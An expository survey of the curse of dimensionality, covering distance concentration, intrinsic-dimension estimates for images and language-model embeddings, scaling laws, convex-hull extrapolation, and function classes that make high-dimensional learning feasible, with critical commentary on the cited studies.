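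Distances concentrate only if the number of data points does not grow too fast as the dimension increases. Beyer and colleagues consider points drawn at random from the corners of a d-dimensional cube. Nearest neighbours become distinct again when the number of points approaches 2^d, the number of corners, which is impractical for large d. In examples like this one, distances concentrate both because the sample is too small to cover the space and because of how the coordinates vary.

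### When they do not

Beyer and colleagues also identified data whose distances stay spread out in high dimensions. One example is points along a diagonal line, where finding the nearest point is a one-dimensional problem. They simulated points on a two-dimensional plane inside spaces of up to 100 dimensions, and the contrast between near and far points stayed about the same as in two dimensions.

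In *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful* (2009), Durrant and Kabán proved the converse theorem that if the relative variance does not tend to zero, the farthest and nearest distances do not become equal. The theorem requires a sample large enough for the mean distance to lie between the smallest and largest observed distances.

They applied this to data in which a few hidden factors influence many measured features and each feature has its own independent noise. In the simplest case, one Gaussian factor adds as much variance as the noise to a fraction f of the features and does not affect the rest. With very many features, the relative variance of the squared distance is then 2/(1 + 1/f)², which is 0.5 if the factor influences every feature and 0.017 if it influences one in ten. If we keep adding features that are pure noise, the relative variance falls to zero. So adding dimensions need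 not cause concentration if enough of the new features carry information about the hidden factor.

Durrant and Kabán also argue that having many hidden factors does not by itself make distances concentrate. In their simulation with up to 1,000 independent factors, the distances stayed spread out. But they drew all the coefficients between 0 and 3, so increasing any factor increased every feature. About three quarters of the variance from the factors then lies along a single direction, so the example is much closer to one-dimensional than the number of factors suggests. When they made the factors' effects perpendicular to one another, the relative variance fell as the number of factors grew.

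Durrant and Kabán's comparison of real datasets is consistent with this. In a set of 25 cancer samples with 9,857 gene measurements each, for nearly every sample, half of the others were at most 1.24 times as far away as the nearest one. Distances were much more spread out in a collection of 1,740 research papers described by 13,649 word counts. They suggest the reason is that gene data contain many irrelevant features. That is plausible, but sample size also matters, because the nearest of 25 points tends to be further away than the nearest of 1,740.

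Clusters are another exception. Houle, Kriegel and colleagues point out in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2010) that many papers confuse weak contrast between distances with the presence of irrelevant features. To see the difference, suppose two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and their centers differ by 1 in every coordinate. The squared distance between two points averages 2d if they are in the same cluster and 3d if they are in different clusters.

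In ten dimensions these averages are 20 and 30, with standard deviations of about 9 and 13, so the two kinds of distance overlap heavily. In 1,000 dimensions they are 2,000 and 3,000, with standard deviations of 89 and 126. Points in the other cluster are still only about 1.22 times as far away, but a point's nearest neighbours are now almost certain to come from its own cluster. But if the centers differed in only ten of the 1,000 coordinates, the gap between the averages would be 10, too small to distinguish from the noise.

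A search can still be useful when the ratio of farthest to nearest distance is low. Houle and colleagues found that comparing points by how many near neighbours they share can be more reliable than using distances, because the ranking of neighbours often still carries information. *The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele, 2022) derives conditions under which neighbours in noisy data are still likely to be the true ones even when distances concentrate. But the choice of nearest point within a tight cluster may still be almost arbitrary.

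### Distances between real pictures

Burfitt and colleagues illustrate distance concentration with CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. Its training set has 50,000 pictures, each represented by 3,072 numbers scaled to between 0 and 1, so every picture is a point in a 3,072-dimensional unit cube. They report a value of 10.056, which they describe as relatively small compared with 55.4, the length of the cube's diagonal.

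The value 10.056 is the difference between the largest and smallest distances between any two pictures, divided by the smallest. Because it is a ratio, it should not be compared with the length of the diagonal. It means that the farthest pair of pictures is about 11 times as far apart as the nearest pair. For 50,000 uniformly random points in the same cube, the ratio would be only about 0.14. By this measure, CIFAR-10 has roughly 70 times as much contrast as it would with independent coordinates, which makes it a better example of real data whose distances do not concentrate.

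Still, the ratio uses only the two most extreme of 1.25 billion pairs, and one pair of almost identical photographs could account for much of it. The distances from each picture to all the others would be better evidence about a typical search.

### Nearest-neighbour search today

Modern search systems often represent a text or picture as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A neural network computes these lists so that similar items get similar lists. A vector database then finds the embeddings nearest to a query. Comparing the query with every stored item is slow, so these databases use shortcuts. One common method, HNSW, links each item to some of its neighbours and follows these links towards the query. Another, IVF, divides the items into groups and searches only the groups closest to the query.

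In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on a million artificial vectors and measured how many of the true ten nearest neighbours each found. When the coordinates were independent Gaussians, both methods missed more neighbours as the number of dimensions rose, and the losses were noticeable by 32 dimensions. When the vectors belonged to five clusters, accuracy stayed high. Each method's settings stayed the same throughout, so the difference came from how the data were distributed.

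Lakshman and colleagues also checked real embeddings from ColBERT, a text-search model, on five standard collections. Even for the query with the least contrast, the farthest vector was between 1.9 and 2.6 times as far away as the nearest. They count any ratio above 1 as meeting their theorem's requirement, but any finite dataset with unequal distances has such a ratio. The theorem applies as the number of dimensions grows without limit, while ColBERT's embeddings have a fixed size. The controlled comparison is stronger evidence that structure in the data matters.

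Lopez Fune is more pessimistic about systems that look up passages for a language model to use in its answer. The experiments used only artificial data, with 500 points and up to 10,000 independent coordinates. Lopez Fune describes the loss of contrast as an intrinsic effect of high-dimensional geometry, but independent coordinates are the simplest case in which Beyer's condition holds. The results show what would happen to embeddings without any structure, but are weak evidence about embeddings trained to place related texts together.

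Even for independent coordinates, weak contrast does not necessarily make the ranking unstable. Lopez Fune argues that the gap between the best and second-best cosine shrinks as the number of dimensions d grows, so that ever smaller errors in the query can swap the two. The gap does shrink like 1/√d. But if the error points in a random direction and its length is a fixed fraction of the query's, its effect on the cosines also shrinks like 1/√d, so the chance of a swap stays about the same. Errors of a fixed size in the cosines themselves, such as those from rounding, would be more likely to cause a swap in higher dimensions.

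### The blessings and their assumptions

Concentration also makes some tasks easier. In a 2000 lecture, Donoho listed it among the "blessings of dimensionality", partly because quantities that hardly vary are easy to predict. Donoho and Jared Tanner later studied the convex hull of random Gaussian points, the smallest convex shape that contains them. In a plane, a rubber band stretched around the points would trace the hull's edge, and most points lie inside it. In high dimensions, as Gorban and colleagues recount, every point is very likely to be a corner of the hull, even if the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension, provided the rate is slow enough.

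It follows that a flat surface can separate any one point from all the others. Gorban and colleagues call results of this kind stochastic separation theorems, and they choose the surface in an especially simple way. To separate a point x, they place the surface just before x, perpendicular to the line from the center to x. Another point y is on the wrong side only if x lies roughly inside the ball whose diameter is the line from the center to y. If all the points are in a ball of radius 1, this smaller ball has a radius of at most one half, so in d dimensions it holds at most 2^(−d) of the volume. For d = 100, that is less than one part in 10^30. If 2.7 million points are drawn uniformly from a 100-dimensional ball, the probability that this method can separate every one of them from the rest is over 99 percent.

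The theorem doesn't require the points to be uniformly distributed or to follow the same distribution, but no region with a tiny volume can hold a large share of the probability. The density can exceed the uniform density by a factor that grows exponentially with the dimension, up to a stated rate. Points along the diagonal of a cube violate this condition, and only the two end points can each be separated from all the others by a flat surface. So data with a low intrinsic dimension, which keeps distances distinct, can lose the guarantee of easy separation.

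Gorban and colleagues used separation to correct the mistakes of a neural network without retraining it. The network detected pedestrians in pictures, and they chose 25 of its false detections at random. They took 4,096 numbers from one of its last layers and reduced them to the directions along which the data varied most. With more than 87 of these directions, a single artificial neuron rejected all 25 false detections without losing any correct ones in the training set. With 50 or fewer, the separation was imperfect. In tests on street video, one neuron removed more than ten false detections without rejecting any real pedestrians, but it gradually began to reject them as the researchers used it to correct more mistakes.

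## Where real data lie: intrinsic dimension

The volumes and distances calculated so far are mostly for points drawn from a uniform or normal distribution. Photographs and sentences are not distributed that way, and many researchers think this is a large part of why machines can learn from them.

### The manifold hypothesis

In a photograph, unlike in random static, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and one change in the scene alters many pixels together. Suppose a camera takes 945-pixel pictures of a face while the head turns and nods and a lamp gets brighter. Three numbers are enough to describe each picture, although listing its pixels takes 945. The pictures therefore lie on a curved three-dimensional surface in a 945-dimensional space.

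A manifold is a set that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the data have coordinates. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two arguments for this hypothesis from a well-known textbook. One is that random pixels almost never form a picture, and the other is that small changes to any picture's brightness or contrast produce many similar pictures nearby.

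The first argument is weaker than it looks, because pictures could be extremely rare among pixel grids without being low-dimensional. For example, a sub-cube with sides of one half fills only about 1 part in 10^284 of the 945-dimensional unit cube, yet it still has 945 dimensions. The second argument gives some directions in which a picture can vary, but not how many there are.

A dataset has intrinsic dimension m if the share of the data within a small distance r of a typical point grows in proportion to r^m. Doubling r doubles the share on a curve, quadruples it on a sheet and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. The strict definition takes the limit as r goes to zero, but a finite dataset has no points that close together, so every estimate describes the data at a particular scale.

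### Estimating the dimension from two neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Suppose the data around a point are spread evenly in m dimensions. Given the distance to the second neighbour, the first is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius. A ball half as wide has 2^(−m) of the volume, so the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 2^(−m). More generally, it is more than x times as far away with probability x^(−m). This probability doesn't depend on the ambient dimension or the density of the data.

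Half of the ratios should therefore exceed 2^(1/m), which means that m is about log 2 divided by the logarithm of the median ratio. Here are made-up distances for five points:

| Point | Nearest neighbour | Second-nearest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |

The median ratio is 1.4, which gives an estimated dimension of log 2/log 1.4, or 2.06, so the points seem to come from a two-dimensional sheet. But five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. A median of 1.5 would have given a dimension of 1.7.

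Facco and colleagues use nearly all the ratios instead of the median alone. For each ratio, they plot the negative logarithm of the fraction of ratios larger than it against the logarithm of the ratio itself, then fit a straight line through the origin. The slope of the line is the estimated dimension. They leave out the largest tenth of the ratios because a few outliers can tilt the line. With 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, leaving them out raised the estimate from 6 to 22. An older method by Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel uses the distances from each point to its k nearest neighbours. It divides the k-th distance by each shorter one, averages the logarithms of the results, and takes 1 over that average as the estimate.

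These methods get harder to use as the dimension rises. The median ratio is 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred, so small errors in the ratio matter more. The nearest neighbours in a realistic sample also become almost as distant as the other points, and data are rarely spread evenly over such distances.

Noise is another difficulty, because it makes the estimate depend on scale. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a flat sheet and added a tiny amount of noise in 20 directions. In subsamples of about 1,000 points, the estimated dimension was 2. With many more points, neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter, and the estimate rose. Each estimate is correct at its own scale. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) ext

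ends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise and lets the user vary the scale.

### How many dimensions pictures have

Pope and colleagues applied the Levina–Bickel method to standard image datasets. Their estimates varied with the number of neighbours used, from 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, whose handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose photographs have 150,528 coordinates each.

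They checked the method on pictures from BigGAN, a generator that turns 128 random numbers into a picture. If all but ten of the numbers stay fixed, the pictures can have at most ten dimensions, and the estimates for pictures of one dog breed came out near ten. But when they let 64 of the numbers vary, 10,000 pictures gave estimates between 20 and 32, and letting all 128 vary gave almost the same result. So the ImageNet estimate could also be much too low, although having over a million pictures should help. In another test, they added noise to CIFAR-10 in 2,560 dimensions and got estimates of at most 197.

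Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, estimated intrinsic dimension using a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. If we add a little noise to a picture, the model's correction points back towards the manifold, nearly at right angles to it. Repeating this for many noisy copies of the picture and counting the independent directions among the corrections gives the number of directions that lead off the manifold. The remaining directions lie along the manifold, and their number is its dimension.

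They compared the two approaches on artificial pictures of squares, for which they knew the true dimension:

| True dimension | Levina–Bickel estimate | Diffusion estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 11 |
| 20 | 14–15 | 22 |
| 100 | 34–38 | 100 |

On MNIST, the diffusion method's estimates ranged from 66 dimensions for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9, while Levina–Bickel gave 13 or 14 for the whole collection. Stanczuk and colleagues also trained networks to compress each digit into a limited number of values and reconstruct it. The reconstructions were still improving quickly at 14 values and had levelled off by about 152, which supports the higher estimates. However, they report the largest estimate among the images they tried for each digit, and faithful reconstruction includes details that don't matter for recognizing a digit.

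Using a similar method, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, estimated intrinsic dimensions of 125 for sneakers and 596 for pullovers in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel pictures of clothing. The pullover estimate is about three quarters of the pixel count, which is hard to describe as "far fewer". The difference between the two estimates also suggests that a single intrinsic dimension is too simple a description of a whole dataset. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, propose that pictures lie on several disconnected manifolds, each with its own dimension.

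Newer work often measures the intrinsic dimension of the numbers a network computes from a picture instead of the pixels. *Twins* (2026) uses the two-neighbour method and reports about 15 dimensions for the 768 numbers that the image model SigLIP produces. The true value may well be higher, but at this level the bias in the tests above was several dimensions, not hundreds.

### Text and the insides of language models

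A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an embedding. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether these embeddings could come from a smooth manifold. They counted the tokens within distance r of a given token and plotted the logarithm of the count against log r. On a manifold without sharp bends, the plot should be a straight line whose slope is the dimension. They looked for tokens where the slope changed by more than chance would explain.

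Robinson and colleagues found between 33 and 68 irregular tokens in each of four models, about one in a thousand. A single true exception is enough to rule out a manifold, but a sharply curved manifold would also fail the test, and passing it doesn't show that the rest of the tokens lie on a manifold. The dimensions they measured seem more important. In GPT-2, the median was 389 at short distances and 14 at longer ones. In Mistral 7B, the dimensions for the middle half of the tokens ranged from 9 to 220 at short distances. The researchers expect prompts containing irregular tokens to produce less stable answers, but they left the experiments for later.

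Inside the model, each layer recomputes a token's numbers using the surrounding text. *Less is More* (2025) reports that local dimensions also vary widely there. After researchers fine-tuned the model RoBERTa on a set of dialogues, the average local dimension fell markedly for held-out dialogues from the same set but hardly at all for Wikipedia or Reddit text. A drop in local dimension may therefore be a sign that the model has specialized.

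Many studies have found that the estimated dimension rises through a network's early layers and falls later. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true dimension can't rise, because each layer of a typical network is a Lipschitz map. Such a map magnifies distances by at most a fixed factor and never increases the dimension. Yet the estimates rose in three language models given 10,000 passages each. Distances to near and far neighbours had grown by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1 and the estimates up. The pattern closely matched a measure of how evenly the variation spreads over directions.

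Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates don't track the intrinsic dimension, even in relative terms. That is correct under the strict definition, which may not be the useful one. A sheet of paper is three-dimensional, though it looks two-dimensional if the sample points are a centimeter apart. If a network layer stretches the paper's thickness a thousandfold, an estimate from those points will rise from 2 to 3, and covering the paper with centimeter cells really will be harder. Schulte and Rügamer also prove that a language model's embeddings have dimension zero, because a vocabulary is a finite set of points. This is also correct, but we can't infer from it how many examples a learner needs.

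### When low dimension makes learning easier

For data on an m-dimensional manifold, m can replace the ambient dimension in Stone's rate, just as 1 does for inputs along a curve. If the target function has s derivatives, the error then shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+m)). Several proofs since 2019 show that neural networks can adapt to the lower dimension in this way. These results assume that the manifold is smooth and not too large, that examples fall in every part of it, and that the target function is smooth along it.

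Low intrinsic dimension enormously reduces the number of examples needed, but not by enough to explain how networks learn from photographs. For a function with one derivative, noise of size 1 and a target error of 0.1, the earlier formula gives 10^(m+2) examples, ignoring constants. Pope and colleagues estimated that ImageNet has 26 to 43 dimensions, which would require between 10^28 and 10^45 examples, yet networks learn to classify ImageNet from about a million labelled pictures. If the higher estimates from diffusion models are more accurate, the gap is even wider. Something else about the task must help, such as the form of the function.

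A low intrinsic dimension can also fail to help at all. Kiani and colleagues constructed a smooth one-dimensional curve in an n-dimensional cube that passes near exponentially many of the cube's corners. A curve that passed every corner of a 100-dimensional cube would pass about 10^30 of them, so covering it would take an astronomical number of examples. They prove that any algorithm that works from approximate averages over the data, as gradient descent essentially does, needs exponentially many steps to learn certain small neural networks on these curves. The intrinsic dimension determines how fast the covering number grows as the cells shrink, but the number at any given cell size also depends on the length or volume of the region where the data lie.

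Kiani and colleagues show that if the examples can cover the manifold, a learner can copy the value at a nearby example. In their experiments, 1,000 examples on a ten-dimensional sphere were enough for a low error regardless of the ambient dimension. But training on the winding curve failed once the ambient dimension was large, even with new examples at every step.

Data can also be easy to learn from without lying on a low-dimensional manifold. Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, study inputs whose d coordinates fall into a few groups, with each coordinate a noisy reading of its group's hidden yes-or-no variable. Independent noise can spread these inputs over all d dimensions, but the readings in a group can be combined to recover the hidden variable, and the number of examples needed grows only like the square of log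 d. The proof requires that the total signal keep pace with the noise as d grows and that no group's signal be vanishingly weak. It also assumes a simplified form of training and a fixed number of hidden variables, N. The network's size and the number of training steps grow exponentially with N, so the curse applies to the number of hidden variables instead of the number of coordinates.

Experiments mostly support the view that intrinsic dimension matters more than ambient dimension. Pope and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two breeds of dog in pictures generated by BigGAN. The networks needed more examples to reach a given accuracy when more of the generator's inputs varied, but enlarging the pictures made little difference. Enlarging them was a fairly weak test, because it was done by duplicating pixels, which adds coordinates but no variation. Real datasets with higher intrinsic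 dimension also generally required more examples, with some exceptions, and Pope and colleagues concluded that intrinsic dimension is only one influence on how many examples a network needs.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that describes how a model's loss falls as the model or its training set grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the loss of language models falls in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so ten times as many parameters reduce it by about 16 percent.

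In the same year, Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that the exponent comes from the data's intrinsic dimension. In their argument, a network with N parameters divides an m-dimensional manifold into about N pieces, each about N^(−1/m) wide, and fits a linear function on each. The error on a piece is proportional to the square of its width. The loss is roughly the square of the error, so it falls like N^(−4/m). An exponent of 0.076 would then correspond to about 53 dimensions. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, makes a related argument for the number of training examples, D. The typical distance to the nearest example shrinks like D^(−1/m), which again gives an exponent inversely proportional to m.

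The formula worked well for small artificial networks in which Sharma and Kaplan could set the dimension themselves. It is hard to test on language models because neither side of the equation is well known. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a law with an added constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove. Their exponent for parameters was 0.34, which by the same formula would mean 12 dimensions instead of 53. The independent estimates of m came from activity inside trained networks, and Schulte and Rügamer have since shown that such estimates can move in the wrong direction.

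Recent evidence supports the general idea more than the formula. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) describes diffusion models trained on artificial pictures with 10 or 100 intrinsic dimensions. Errors were consistently lower with 10 dimensions, and the gap widened slightly as the number of training pictures rose from 1,000 to 10,000. A larger exponent for 10 dimensions would produce this pattern, but results for only two intrinsic dimensions over a tenfold range of data can't distinguish 4/m from other formulas.

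In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore proposed an explanation for scaling that doesn't involve the data's dimension. They argued that language models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The squared cosine between two random directions in w dimensions averages 1/w, so the interference between features, and therefore the loss, falls in proportion to 1/w. They found that open language models roughly follow this pattern. If they are right, a scaling exponent is poor evidence about the dimension of text.

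### New points and the convex hull

In many dimensions, a random point usually lies outside the convex hull of the others. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, asked what this means for learning. They say that a model interpolates at a new point if the point lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, and extrapolates otherwise. For points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, a 1988 theorem shows that new points begin to fall inside the hull at about 2^(d/2)/d examples. That is about 700,000 examples in 50 dimensions and 10^13 in 100. For the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 picture, it would be about 10^459.

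A low intrinsic dimension doesn't necessarily reduce the number of examples needed for new points to fall inside the convex hull of the old ones. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Points on the diagonal of a cube lie on a straight line, so nearly every new point falls between two old ones. But for a curve that bends through all d dimensions, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with d, as Balestriero and colleagues confirmed by simulation.

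They also tested real pictures, using a network trained on ImageNet to turn each one into 512 numbers. They then kept only some of these numbers and checked whether test pictures fell inside the convex hull of the training pictures. With ten numbers, at least 90 percent did. With 30, 14 percent of the MNIST pictures did, and at most 1 percent of those from CIFAR and ImageNet.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models almost always extrapolate, and that since these models perform well, whether new points are inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will generalize. The second conclusion is more useful. Suppose 1,000 training points are evenly spaced around a circle. Every new point on the circle is outside their hull, but by at most five millionths of the radius, and copying the value of the nearest example would predict a smooth function very well. A model can also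 generalize outside the hull without nearby examples. In a hundred dimensions, a modest number of noisy examples is enough to determine a linear function accurately, although nearly all new points are outside their hull.

*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) measures how far outside the hull new points lie. For CIFAR-10 test pictures, it puts the distance at about 27 percent of the hull's diameter and describes them as not too far outside. That distance is hardly negligible, so the circle isn't a complete answer for photographs. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise calls the extrapolation "significant yet limited" and finds that image classification requires it even with 64 features. For some datasets, whether a new point lies inside the hull is uninformative. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that if there are more dimensions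 than examples, as in the study of 100 patients and 1,000 genes, the hull is flat and a new point will almost never be in it.

In ordinary speech, extrapolating means predicting for cases unlike those already seen, such as applying a model trained on daytime photographs to photographs taken at night. The test pictures in these experiments came from the same collections as the training pictures, so we can infer little from the convex-hull result about that kind of extrapolation. The result also doesn't imply that learning needs exponentially many examples, because the number needed depends on how the function behaves between and beyond the examples, not only on where the points lie.

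## What the function being learned depends on

A simple enough function can be easy to learn even when the inputs fill every dimension of a space. Suppose the inputs are spread uniformly over the 100-dimensional cube, but the function depends only on the seventeenth coordinate. A learner who knows this can ignore the other 99. By Stone's rate with one derivative, about 1,000 noisy examples are then enough for an error of 0.1, compared with 10^102 for a function of all 100 coordinates. The effective dimension of a function is the number of directions on which it depends appreciably. In this example it is one, although the intrinsic dimension of the data is 100.

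If a function depends on only one of 100 coordinates and we don't know which, we can fit a function to each coordinate in turn and keep the one that predicts best on new examples. This takes 100 times as much computation as when we know the right coordinate, but only slightly more data, because the number of examples needed to choose among N candidates grows like log N.

Stone's lower bound relies on a bump confined to one small cell, and a function of a single coordinate can't contain one. If such a function depends on the seventeenth coordinate and has a bump 0.1 wide, the bump extends across the full range of all the other coordinates. It takes up a tenth of the cube, so a tenth of the samples land on it.

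### A few directions, or a sum of small parts

The directions that affect a function's value need not line up with the coordinates. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) describes the multi-index model, f(x) = g(Lx), where the matrix L turns the d coordinates of x into r weighted sums and g is a function of those sums. If L is known, r replaces d in Stone's rate, and the error shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+r)). With two directions (r = 2) and one derivative (s = 1), reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 examples.

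If L is unknown, we can cover the set of possible directions with a fine grid and test each candidate. The number of candidates is exponential in d, but the number of examples needed to choose among them depends on its logarithm, which is only proportional to d. For a single-index model, where r is 1, statisticians have used this kind of argument to prove that the one-dimensional rate is achievable without knowing the direction. However, testing every candidate takes time exponential in d.

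A function can also depend on every coordinate and still be simple. *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes additive models, in which f is a sum of functions that each use a small group of coordinates. Stone proved in 1985 that if each group is a single coordinate and each function has s derivatives, the error with n examples shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+1)), as it does in one dimension. The squared errors of the parts add up, so with 100 parts, a total error of 0.1 requires an error of 0.01 in each. If s = 1, that takes about a million examples.

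Interactions between coordinates increase the number of examples needed. With a separate function for each of the 4,950 pairs of coordinates, the same calculation gives about 2.5 × 10^11 examples. The size of the groups replaces the dimension in Stone's exponent, and each part has to be more accurate when there are more groups.

### Composition of small functions

In a composition of functions, all the coordinates can interact, but only a few at a time. For example, we can combine eight inputs in pairs to get four numbers, combine those in pairs to get two, and combine the two to get the result. This takes seven functions of two variables each. Danhofer and colleagues call a function compositionally sparse if we can build it by composing functions of at most a fixed number of variables, and if the number of these functions grows at most polynomially with the dimension d.

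Tomaso Poggio, one of the paper's authors, had proved with other colleagues in 2017 that deep neural networks can take advantage of this structure. To approximate such a function with an error of ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters. A deep network whose connections follow the composition needs about dε^(−2). For 100 inputs and an error of 0.1, that is 10^100 parameters against 10,000. The saving is easy to see from the cell count, since each two-variable function needs only (1/ε)² cells and there are about d of them. (The later functions must not greatly magnify the errors of the earlier ones.)

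Later proofs extended the result from the number of parameters a network needs to the number of training examples. If each small function has at most c variables, c replaces d in Stone's rate, apart from logarithmic factors. However, these proofs assume that training finds a network close to the best possible fit, which gradient descent may fail to do.

Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. The calculation is equivalent to a circuit of logic gates that each take a few inputs, and the number of gates grows polynomially with the number of inputs to the function. They infer that nearly all current learning problems have this structure. They may be right, but secure encryption functions have it too and are hard to learn, so compositional sparsity is a weak explanation of why some problems are easier to learn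 than others. The figure of dε^(−2) doesn't apply to every function of this kind, because a circuit can have far more than d gates and a logic gate is not a smooth function.

### Barron's class

In 1993 the statistician Andrew Barron found a class of functions that a network with one hidden layer can approximate at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension. We can write most well-behaved functions as a sum of waves, each with its own direction, frequency and strength. Barron required the total strength of the waves, weighted by frequency, to be finite. For a function f with Fourier transform f̂, this total is C = ∫|ω|·|f̂(ω)| dω. A network with n hidden units can then approximate f with a root-mean-square error of at most 2C/√n over a ball of radius 1.

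The proof is a Monte Carlo argument that samples hidden units instead of points. Barron's condition lets us write f as an average over a very large collection of units. If we draw n of them at random, their average differs from f by about 1/√n, as in any Monte Carlo estimate. At least one draw must do as well as is typical, so a good network with n units exists. Barron later also bounded the number of examples needed. If we set C to 1 and ignore the other constants, the bound is about 17 million examples for an error of 0.1 in 100 dimensions.

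The bound can still depend on the dimension through C. For the bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2), C is at most √d, which is harmless. But a function with a bump of random sign in every 0.1-wide cell of a ten-dimensional cube has a C roughly 10^5 times that of a single bump. The number of hidden units in the bound grows with the square of C, so it rises by a factor of 10^10, which is also the number of cells. A single bump is no problem, because it takes up so little of the cube that missing it hardly changes the average error.

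An error rate can also barely depend on the dimension and still be very slow. *Sparse-Aware Neural Networks for Nonlinear Functionals* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose input is itself a function, such as an image described by its brightness at every point. For inputs that a few standard patterns can approximate well, it proves an error bound where the dimension affects only a power of log log K, where K is the number of nonzero parameters. But the bound's main term shrinks only as a power of 1/log K. If that power is 1, halving the main term requires squaring the number of parameters, for example from a million to a trillion.

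### Grid search and random search

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training a model, such as the size of the training steps or the number of layers. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compare choosing hyperparameters from a grid with choosing them at random. Suppose there are two hyperparameters, only one of which matters, and enough time for nine trials. A three-by-three grid tests only three values of the important one, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different values of it.

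If the good values of the important hyperparameter cover a tenth of its range, nine random trials have a 61 percent chance of finding one. A three-by-three grid also takes nine trials but tests only three values of that hyperparameter, so its chance is about 30 percent if the good range is equally likely to be anywhere. The gap widens quickly with more hyperparameters. With six, a grid that tries three values of each takes 729 trials and tests only three values of the important one, while 729 random trials test 729 values of it.

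Random search's advantage over grid search depends on low effective dimension. When two hyperparameters both matter and the good settings form a square one third as wide as the full range, an evenly spaced three-by-three grid always hits that square. Nine random trials all miss it 35 percent of the time.

Bergstra and Bengio repeated a large study that had used grid search to configure neural networks, this time using random search, and found models that were as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time. In most of their datasets only a few hyperparameters mattered much, but these differed from one dataset to another. This is a strong practical argument for random search, because it doesn't require knowing the important hyperparameters in advance.

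### Pricing a mortgage security in 360 dimensions

A mortgage-backed security pays its owners from many homeowners' monthly payments, often over 30 years. Its value depends on interest rates in each of the 360 months, partly because people repay early when rates fall. To price it, analysts average over many possible interest rate paths, each of which takes 360 random numbers.

Quasi-Monte Carlo methods replace the random points with points that a formula spreads more evenly. The usual bound on their error is proportional to (log n)^d/n. In a few dimensions this is much better than the 1/√n of ordinary Monte Carlo. But for d = 360, the bound grows with every added point until n reaches e^360, or about 10^156. So it was surprising when Spassimir Paskov and Joseph Traub reported in 1995 that quasi-Monte Carlo priced a 360-dimensional mortgage security more accurately than random sampling.

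Russel Caflisch, William Morokoff and Art Owen proposed an explanation in 1997, using two definitions of effective dimension. Both start by splitting a function into parts that depend on one variable, on two variables together, and so on, so that the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the function. In the superposition sense, the effective dimension is the smallest k for which the parts with at most k variables account for 99 percent of the variance. In the truncation sense, it is the smallest k for which the parts that use only the first k variables account for that share. For example, a sum of 360 one-variable functions with equal variances, each in a different variable, has an effective dimension of 1 in the superposition sense and 357 in the truncation sense.

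Points spread evenly in 360 dimensions are usually also spread evenly in each coordinate or pair of coordinates, especially the early ones. If the function is close to a sum of parts that each depend on only a few coordinates, the error is close to a sum of low-dimensional errors, which is far smaller than the general bound.

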